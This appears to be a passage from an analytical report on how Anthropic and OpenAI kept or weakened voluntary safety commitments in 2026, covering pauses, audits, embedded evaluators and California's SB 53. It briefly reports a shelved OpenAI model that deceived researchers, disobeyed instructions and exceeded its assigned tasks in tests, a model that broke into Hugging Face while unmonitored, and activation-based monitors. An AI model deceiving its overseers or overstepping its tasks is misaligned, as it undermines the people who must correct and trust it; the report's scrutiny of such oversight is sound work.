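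Williams and Freund still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a convincing signal of danger and might have moved others to act. A report admitting that the risk is too high would not have the same effect if the company carried on anyway. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, much as members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme assessed themselves. Williams and Freund argued that, by its own logic, the company should have been pushing harder for regulation. Three months later, Anthropic called for government power to block dangerous releases.

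Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed having an option to slow or pause the whole field. According to the Future of Life Institute, a pause would require well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms others could verify. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered to pause first, and their proposals did not define what would start or end the pause.

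### Restraint in late 2026

Both companies nevertheless held back voluntarily later that year. In August OpenAI paused its largest training run and about two weeks of other training, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It did so partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face and partly because an upcoming model called Astra appeared to have reached the "critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. The company also began rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer suited the models OpenAI was building.

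On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The company was still working on a framework to set this out.

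Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a real sacrifice for OpenAI, but probably a limited one. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. It is easier for a company that releases models this often to skip one release than to stop developing models.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

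The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a much smaller effect. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or a third to half of a day per week of delay, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one large training run but continued its research.

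Anthropic's separate 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research would do more. The group estimates that keeping to this wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These estimates are very uncertain. The group was also unlikely to be satisfied with six weeks, because it wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. The estimate covers only when dangerous abilities arrive. Six weeks of better security could still matter if it stopped someone from stealing the weights, though outsiders cannot yet judge how much security improved.

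The delay did not seem to worry investors. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a record share sale less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose on the news (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise is some evidence that a leading company can briefly delay a release on its own without losing investors' confidence. We can't infer much from it about whether the company could stop for a year.

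These decisions show that labs will sometimes give up time or a product when no law requires it. They are weaker evidence that labs keep written promises. Anthropic delayed its training run nine months after dropping the pledge that might have required a pause, and it was free to choose the length of the delay and the conditions for restarting. OpenAI's August pause is better evidence for written rules, because a threshold in its framework helped prompt it.

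### What scorecards miss

OpenAI had the highest score in the audit by Wang and colleagues and led the index's risk-assessment area, based on evidence up to early June. But it was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Graders working from public documents could hardly have known that the monitoring was off. The index came close to the problem when it criticised OpenAI for finishing outside tests only after a period of broad internal use.

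OpenAI has since required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs. Smaller classifiers check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Constantin reports that this adds about 20% to the computing cost. A company can publicly describe such a system and later switch it off to save money, and a scorecard would not show the change.

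Outsiders cannot always tell who is doing a lab's safety work. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Its index does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough, and this omission can hide carelessness. Wang and colleagues instead counted missing evidence as a zero, which can make a careful company look careless. Neither audit can measure safety culture well.

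Outside assessors can see more when they work inside a company. In November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot has procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. It could give the public better evidence than a scorecard if the assessors can publish unwelcome findings.

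Evaluators whom a company invites in can see a problem but may be unable to get it corrected, because they cannot fine the company. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

### When the law enforces a company's own rules

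California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and lets the state seek a penalty if they don't. Anthropic once missed a testing deadline by three days. If that deadline had been in a framework under the act, the company could still have lengthened the interval for future tests, but it could not have excused the late ones, and the state could have sought a penalty for them.

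A company can still weaken a voluntary commitment before it becomes inconvenient. For example, a developer that expects its next model to reach a threshold that triggers burdensome safeguards can raise the threshold first. It must publish the change, so legislators and journalists learn that the rule is weaker, but the stronger safeguard no longer applies.

Companies can also partly choose which promises are enforceable. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. California may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep ambitious goals out of the compliance document, or to call them non-binding, as Anthropic does with the goals in its safety roadmap.

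Version 3.0 appeared eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing suggests that the law may have influenced the decision, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason. The law may also have had a good effect. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits. Legal duties may encourage companies to write longer frameworks with fewer firm promises.

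Anthropic most weakened its promises to pause work, to protect model weights against hostile states and to set safeguards far in advance, none of which is required by law. It has kept or expanded its public reporting and its yearly outside review of compliance, and legislators have since taken up both. Legal pressure may explain some of this difference, but reports and reviews also cost much less than stopping work. The cost of a pause makes it hard for a company to promise and for a legislature to require.
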